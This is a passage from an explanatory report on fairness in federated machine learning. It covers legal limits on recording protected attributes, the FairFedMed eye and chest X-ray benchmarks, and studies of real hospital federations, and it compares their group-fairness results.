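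The AEPD and EDPS also warn that a federation cannot compare its members' data directly, which makes poor quality and bias harder to find. In one method they describe, the server requests statistics about each dataset and gives more weight to those that resemble the others, treating similarity as a sign of quality. This might catch a faulty dataset, but it would also reduce the influence of a hospital with unusual patients. They also suggest that participants rebalance their own data before training, which has the same limitation as local reweighting.

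### When lenders may not ask

US law goes further. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, because a lender cannot deliberately discriminate on information it does not have. The main exception is for mortgages on people's homes, where regulators use the answers to monitor lending. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance with the Act, but this exception is meant for detecting violations rather than providing training data.

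A federation of US credit-card companies would therefore usually lack the data for any method that requires race or sex. Mortgage lenders have the data, but they could break the same Act by using it to set different thresholds for different groups. Researchers often assume that the data is available. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumes that both the participants and the server know the protected groups.

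If three of ten lenders record race, those three can still correct for bias in their own training. Such partial correction worked on the Adult data, but the participants there had similar populations. The three lenders could not detect or correct a bias that appeared only among the other seven lenders' customers.

### Ways round a missing attribute

A participant can estimate race from a proxy, usually a person's surname and address. The standard calculation combines the two:

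$$\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto \Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times \Pr(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and 0.04% of all Black people and 0.01% of all White people live in a certain area. Someone with that surname who lives there then has an 80% probability of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

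Such estimates can make a gap look much narrower than it is, as in the LinkedIn example. They also require census tables by race, which France and Germany do not compile, so an international federation could not use them everywhere. The GDPR still applies when race is guessed, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information count as sensitive too.

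Another option is a trusted third party that holds the protected attributes and matches them with the lenders' decisions. This works for an occasional audit, although repeated answers can reveal individuals' groups. It works less well for training, because reweighting gives men and women with the same outcome different weights. A third party that sent the lender a weight for each record would therefore reveal every customer's sex. To keep this secret, the third party would have to calculate the weighted update itself, and it would need the rest of each customer's record to do so. A third party holding everyone's race is also an attractive target for theft, and under Article 4a no participant could send it that information.

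Encryption removes the need to trust one organisation with customers' sensitive attributes. In Blind Justice, for example, customers split theirs between a company and a regulator. But unless a public body collected the attributes, a US lender would still have to ask customers for them, which Regulation B forbids. In Europe, it is unsettled whether sending another organisation half of an encrypted attribute counts as giving it access to sensitive data.

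The results of any method that uses self-reported race also depend on who reports it. Suppose a lender approves 75% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, but only half of the Black applicants state their race. If the lender approved 70% of the Black applicants who answered and 50% of those who did not, the measured gap would be 5 percentage points instead of 15. Encryption would protect the answers but could not correct this error.

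## Evidence from realistic data and working federations

Most results so far come from public datasets that researchers divided among simulated participants. A few studies use records from several real institutions, and at least one trained its model through a working federation of hospitals. These studies give good evidence that federated training can make a model more accurate, especially for small hospitals, but very little evidence on whether it narrows the gaps between demographic groups.

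### What researchers test

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning published up to December 2024, recording each paper's definition of fairness, real-world examples and test data. Fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data specific to the intended field. Papers on group fairness often mention finance, justice or healthcare, but usually divide the Adult, COMPAS or CelebA dataset among artificial participants. A few, including Chang and Shokri's, use census data from US states, which at least preserves real differences between places. Only one group-fairness paper, in which Chu and colleagues made predictions about students, both started from a real federated setting and used data from one.

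The review may miss medical studies that compare their results across groups. Taik and colleagues searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for "federated learning" together with "fair" or "bias". That search would probably not find a clinical paper on predicting COVID-19 outcomes, even if the paper compared Black and White patients.

Reviews of medical research seem to disagree about how common fairness checks are. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) counts 32 of 38 studies as explicitly addressing fairness, but a study could qualify by discussing equity without measuring it. Half of the 38 dealt with participant parity. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) describes formal assessment of fairness as uncommon in its field. It also remains normal for studies to simulate a federation. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum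 learning and progressive loss* (2026) created all its sites from a single collection of radiographs, and acknowledged that this was no substitute for a real federation.

### Five criticisms of the research

The best-supported of Taik and colleagues' five criticisms is that test data is unrealistic. They accept that simulations are easy to control and repeat. But when researchers imitate a minority by making one kind of picture rare, they leave out the reasons why real minorities are missing from the data or have inaccurate records.

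Another criticism is that many papers describe a federation as a server and its "clients" without specifying whom they want to protect. A better result for a client could benefit a hospital, its doctors or its patients. This ambiguity is a serious problem for work on participant parity. It matters less for papers on group fairness, which by definition compare groups of people, although they can still be vague about the harm an error causes.

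The criticism that proportional rewards protect the system rather than its users applies to fewer papers than Taik and colleagues suggest. They say papers on such rewards make up almost a third of the total, but their own count is 26 of 121, or about a fifth.

The fourth criticism is that researchers correct one or two stages of training and neglect the rest. Many group-fairness methods change both local training and averaging, but Taik and colleagues found only one that changes which participants train in each round. That omission matters little for institutions, which can usually all take part in every round. For them, the choice of what to predict is the more important neglected stage. If lenders train a model to predict past approvals when they want to know who will repay, no averaging rule can correct the mistake.

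Taik and colleagues argue that one definition of fairness is rarely enough. In their hypothetical example, several banks train a shared model to detect fraud. The banks want the model to work equally well for each of them, to treat different groups of customers alike, and to be protected from sabotage by any bank. Rewarding large contributions could penalise a bank that serves mostly minority customers. The argument is sound. Taik and colleagues recommend involving the people affected, which settles who should decide, but they do not say which aim the banks should give up when they cannot meet them all.

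### Eye scans from three artificial sites

The *FairFedMed* researchers built their benchmark because no medical dataset existed for studying group fairness in federated learning. Its first part covers 16,681 patients of Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a large US eye hospital. Each patient has a flat image of the retina and a three-dimensional scan, which the model uses to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. About 77% of the patients are White, 15% Black and 8% Asian, and 49% of all patients have glaucoma. The researchers divided the patients into three sites of similar size with slightly different mixes of patients.

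They also proposed a training method, FairLoRA. It starts with CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with text, and leaves CLIP's own parameters unchanged. The sites train only a small addition to some of those parameters:

$$\Delta W = U S_g V$$

All patients share the matrices $U$ and $V$, while $S_g$ is a list of scaling factors, 12 in the main version, for the patient's group $g$. Training on a Black patient's record updates $U$, $V$ and only the scaling factors for Black patients. The groups share most of what the model learns, but the model can weight the same visual feature differently for each group. The server averages each part across the sites.

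The model can choose the right factors only if the patient's race is recorded. If race is missing, it can use an average of all the groups' factors, weighted by each group's share of the population. Using this average widened the equal opportunity gap on the three-dimensional scans only from 0.177 to 0.184.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows results by race on the flat images at two of the three sites. PromptFL is a federated method that trains only the text input to CLIP. The table leaves out FedAvg's equal opportunity gaps because the benchmark lists identical figures for both kinds of scan, which suggests a copying error.

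| Site and method | AUC, all patients | Asian | Black | White | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 2, FedAvg | 74.6% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 71.9% | – |
| Site 2, PromptFL | 72.6% | 76.3% | 70.1% | 73.1% | 0.150 |
| Site 2, FairLoRA | 80.2% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 81.2% | 0.198 |
| Site 3, FedAvg | 74.2% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 71.2% | – |
| Site 3, PromptFL | 74.7% | 72.5% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 0.097 |
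| Site 3, FairLoRA | 78.7% | 81.9% | 71.0% | 78.8% | 0.280 |

FairLoRA had the highest overall AUC at both sites, but White patients received most of the benefit. Compared with FedAvg, it raised their AUC by 9.3 and 7.6 percentage points and lowered Black patients' AUC by 5.9 and 2.3 points. The lowest group AUC hardly changed, but it belonged to White patients under FedAvg and to Black patients under FairLoRA.

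FairLoRA's equal opportunity gaps were also wider than PromptFL's, and at site 3 almost three times as wide. The researchers describe the gaps as slightly higher but still competitive. They prefer another measure, the equity-scaled AUC, which divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of its distances from each group's AUC:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_g |\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_g|}$$

This measure combines accuracy and fairness, so an improvement in one can hide a failure in the other. A model with an AUC of 0.75 for everyone scores 0.75. A model with an AUC of 0.90 for one group, 0.80 for another and 0.85 overall scores 0.85/1.10, or 0.77, so it ranks higher despite the gap between groups.

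FairLoRA did better on the three-dimensional scans. At the same two sites, every racial group's AUC was 4 to 5 points higher than with PromptFL. The equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in detection rates between groups, still did not narrow. It was 0.172 with FairLoRA and 0.151 with PromptFL at site 2, and 0.162 and 0.159 at site 3.

Such small differences in the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers reserved a fifth of the patients for testing, or about 1,100 per site. If each site had the same mix as the hospital, about 93 of each site's test patients would be Asian, and 46 of those would have glaucoma. A detection rate of 70% among 46 patients has a 95% margin of error of 13 percentage points. Results by language are even less reliable. Each site would have only about nine Spanish-speaking test patients with glaucoma, so one more missed diagnosis would lower their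 detection rate by 11 points.

The most direct evidence that federation helped comes from comparing FairLoRA trained at single sites with FairLoRA trained across all three. For race on the flat images, federated training raised the overall AUC, the equity-scaled AUC and the AUCs of individual groups by 1 to 3 points on average. The researchers describe no change in the equal opportunity gap for this comparison, so the comparison is evidence of better accuracy for each group rather than greater equality between them.

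### Chest X-rays from two collections

The second part of *FairFedMed* treats two existing collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, as two sites. They come from different institutions, with different patients and imaging practices. The researchers took 10,000 images from each collection, chosen so that 40.5% of the patients at each site had the disease.

FairLoRA's fairness results were much better here. At the MIMIC site, its equal opportunity gap by race was 0.064, compared with 0.211 for PromptFL, and its AUC for Black patients was 82.3%, compared with PromptFL's 70.9%. Its gap between men and women was 0.027, while PromptFL's was 0.062. Its gap by age was 0.078, which was narrower than PromptFL's (0.098) but wider than that of FedOTP (0.063), another method that trains text inputs.

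But these results do not prove that the group-specific factors caused the improvement. CLIP learned from ordinary photographs, and PromptFL does not adapt the part that processes images. On the eye images, standard LoRA, which makes a similar addition to the model but without separate factors for each group, had an AUC 3% higher than PromptFL's and an equity-scaled AUC 6% higher. Much of FairLoRA's advantage on the X-rays could therefore come from adapting the model to medical images. The X-ray comparison did not include FedAvg.

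Both parts of the benchmark leave out differences that could make a real federation less fair. All the eye patients went to the same hospital, which scanned them with one manufacturer's equipment and used one definition of glaucoma. A federation of eye hospitals might use several definitions, and some members might not record race at all. The X-ray sites are more like a real federation, but the benchmark makes them equal in size, so neither dominates FedAvg's average. It also makes the disease equally common at both, which removes a real difference that can make local and global fairness conflict when the hospitals also serve different groups.

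The eye hospital also serves mainly an affluent urban area, as the researchers acknowledge. They plan to test FairLoRA in a working federation.

### When participants want different corrections

Participants may also disagree about which bias to correct. Corbucci and colleagues simulated this with 20 of the census participants. They deleted records to create or increase bias, giving ten participants a wide demographic parity gap by sex and the other ten a wide gap by marital status. Each federation corrected for only one of these attributes.

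Correcting for one attribute can widen the gap for another. Suppose a lender has 100 male applicants, 80 of them unmarried, and 100 female applicants, 20 of them unmarried. It approves 48 men and 48 women, but 53 of the 100 married applicants and only 43 of the 100 unmarried ones. To close the gap by marital status, it approves ten more unmarried people, eight men and two women, because most unmarried applicants are men. The lender now approves 56 men and 50 women.

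Corbucci and colleagues tried three corrections: local reweighting, worst-group training with FedMinMax, and PUFFLE, which adds a fairness penalty to local training. They turned off PUFFLE's optional privacy noise. They compared each federated model with two models that each participant trained alone, one uncorrected and one corrected for that participant's own bias.

Compared with the uncorrected local model, participants generally had a smaller gap if the federation corrected the attribute that was a problem for them, but often had a larger one if it corrected the other attribute. Few participants gained accuracy.

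Most participants reduced their bias more by correcting their local model alone than by joining the federation. A few states, such as Vermont, gained from joining under nearly every method. Joining improved accuracy for more participants than it improved fairness.

This does not prove that federation itself made the models less fair. The corrected local models used exponentiated gradient reduction, which none of the federations used, so their advantage may come partly from a better correction. Corbucci and colleagues also created much of the bias artificially. Even so, a participant should follow their advice and compare a shared model with the fairest model it can train alone before adopting it.

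Corbucci and colleagues' advice to consider federations with other aims has less support. Correcting for marital status often reduced both gaps more than correcting for sex did, even for participants whose main problem was bias by sex. They think this may reflect how the two attributes are related in their data. If so, a federation that corrects for race might not help a hospital whose model is biased by age.

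Dividing the participants into two federations according to their aims worked better. On the income task, this reduced the gaps for both attributes, with a slight loss of accuracy. On the employment task, it reduced the gap by sex for the participants that wanted to correct for sex, but did not reduce the gap by marital status for the others. Participants have to know and disclose their own biases to form such federations. Each federation also learns from fewer people, which may be a problem if it loses most of the records on a small group.

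Another option is to correct for several attributes at once. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) proposes FedIDA, which combines a fairness penalty with oversampling, so that the model trains on records from small groups more often. In the paper's tests on benchmark and clinical data, fairness measures varied less from one test set to another. This makes the results more reliable but does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups.

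### Studies of real institutions

The clearest example of a working federation comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) trained a model called EXAM at 20 institutions on five continents. It used chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results from 16,148 cases to predict how much oxygen support a patient would need. Its average AUC was above 0.92. On average, its AUC was 16% higher than that of a site's standalone model when both were tested on that site's patients, and 38% higher when both were tested on patients from all sites.

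Flores and colleagues think the shared model worked better on patients from elsewhere because a population or age group that is rare at one hospital may be common at another. Advocates make the same argument for why federated learning should reduce bias. But a higher average AUC does not establish this explanation, because more data on the majority could also raise the average. Flores and colleagues compared Black and White patients at only five sites, all in the Boston area, which is weak evidence about a federation that also included hospitals in Asia and South America.

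*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* provides a fuller comparison by group, although its two Florida hospitals belong to the same university, which gathered both sets of records. Performance across groups was similar with federated and pooled training, as described earlier. Those results measure how well the model ranks patients by risk, so they do not rule out an equal opportunity gap. A model could rank Black and White patients equally well but give all Black patients lower scores, and a single threshold would then miss more of their complications.

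The effect of federated training also differed between the two hospitals, which served different populations. Black patients made up 35% of the training patients in Jacksonville and 14% in Gainesville, while 40% and 16% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. For most complications, the federated models were worse than the pooled one at identifying which Jacksonville patients would have the complication without raising false alarms, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. In Gainesville, they performed about as well as the pooled model. Gainesville supplied 74% of the surgeries used for training, which may have contributed to the difference. A federated model can therefore disadvantage one hospital's patients more than another's, even if the pattern between groups within each hospital looks the same.

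Many other studies report accuracy by institution or country. Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, used Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. The table gives the AUC of each model.

| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
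| Trained on Danish data only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Trained on Norwegian data only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

Neither country got a higher AUC for its own patients by joining the federation. Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated training made the model more generalisable, but the federated and Danish models performed almost identically in both countries. The researchers did not report results by sex, age or any other demographic group.

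*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) reports larger gains with data on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. On average, federated training raised the AUC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. Wiqvist and colleagues' federation may have gained so little because they also used logistic regression, which needs less data than a neural network.

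The gains in Brazil were largest at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This could help disadvantaged groups if small hospitals serve more of them, but a more accurate model can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose federation raises the detection rate from 60% to 75% for Black patients and from 70% to 90% for White patients. Detection improves for both groups, but the equal opportunity gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

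In *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* (2026), federated models trained on patient survey data were also more accurate than local models and about as good as pooled ones. In a clinical case study, *FairFML*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied fair federated learning to gender disparities in predicting the outcome of cardiac arrest.

Evidence from finance is further from practice. Fairis, for example, was tested on public credit records divided among simulated participants, and Taik and colleagues describe a hypothetical federation of banks that detects fraud. A working credit federation could provide better evidence, but only if its members are allowed to record protected attributes. Hospitals often have this information already, so they are better placed to compare the shared model's gaps with those of their standalone models.

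### The studies side by side

| Study | Participants | Gap or other outcome measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairFedMed*, flat eye images | Simulated: one hospital's patients divided into three sites | Equal opportunity by race | FairLoRA with PromptFL | Wider gap with FairLoRA at sites 2 and 3 |
| *FairFedMed*, chest X-rays | Simulated federation of two real collections | Equal opportunity by race | FairLoRA with PromptFL | Gap of 0.064 instead of 0.211 at the MIMIC site |
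| Corbucci and colleagues | Simulated: 20 census participants, many with added bias | Demographic parity by sex and marital status | Federated models with corrected local models | Smaller gap for most participants with their own corrected model |
| Flores and colleagues | Real federation of 20 institutions | AUC, with a comparison of Black and White patients at five sites | Federated model with standalone models | AUC 16% higher on each site's own patients |
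| *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* | Two real hospitals, with records gathered by one university | Performance by sex, race and age | Federated models with standalone and pooled models | Similar patterns across groups with federated and pooled training |
| Wiqvist and colleagues | Real registry data from two countries | AUC by country | Federated model with each country's own | No gain in AUC for either country's own patients |
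| Wichmann and colleagues | Real data from 21 hospitals | AUC by hospital | Federated models with standalone models | Largest gains at small hospitals |
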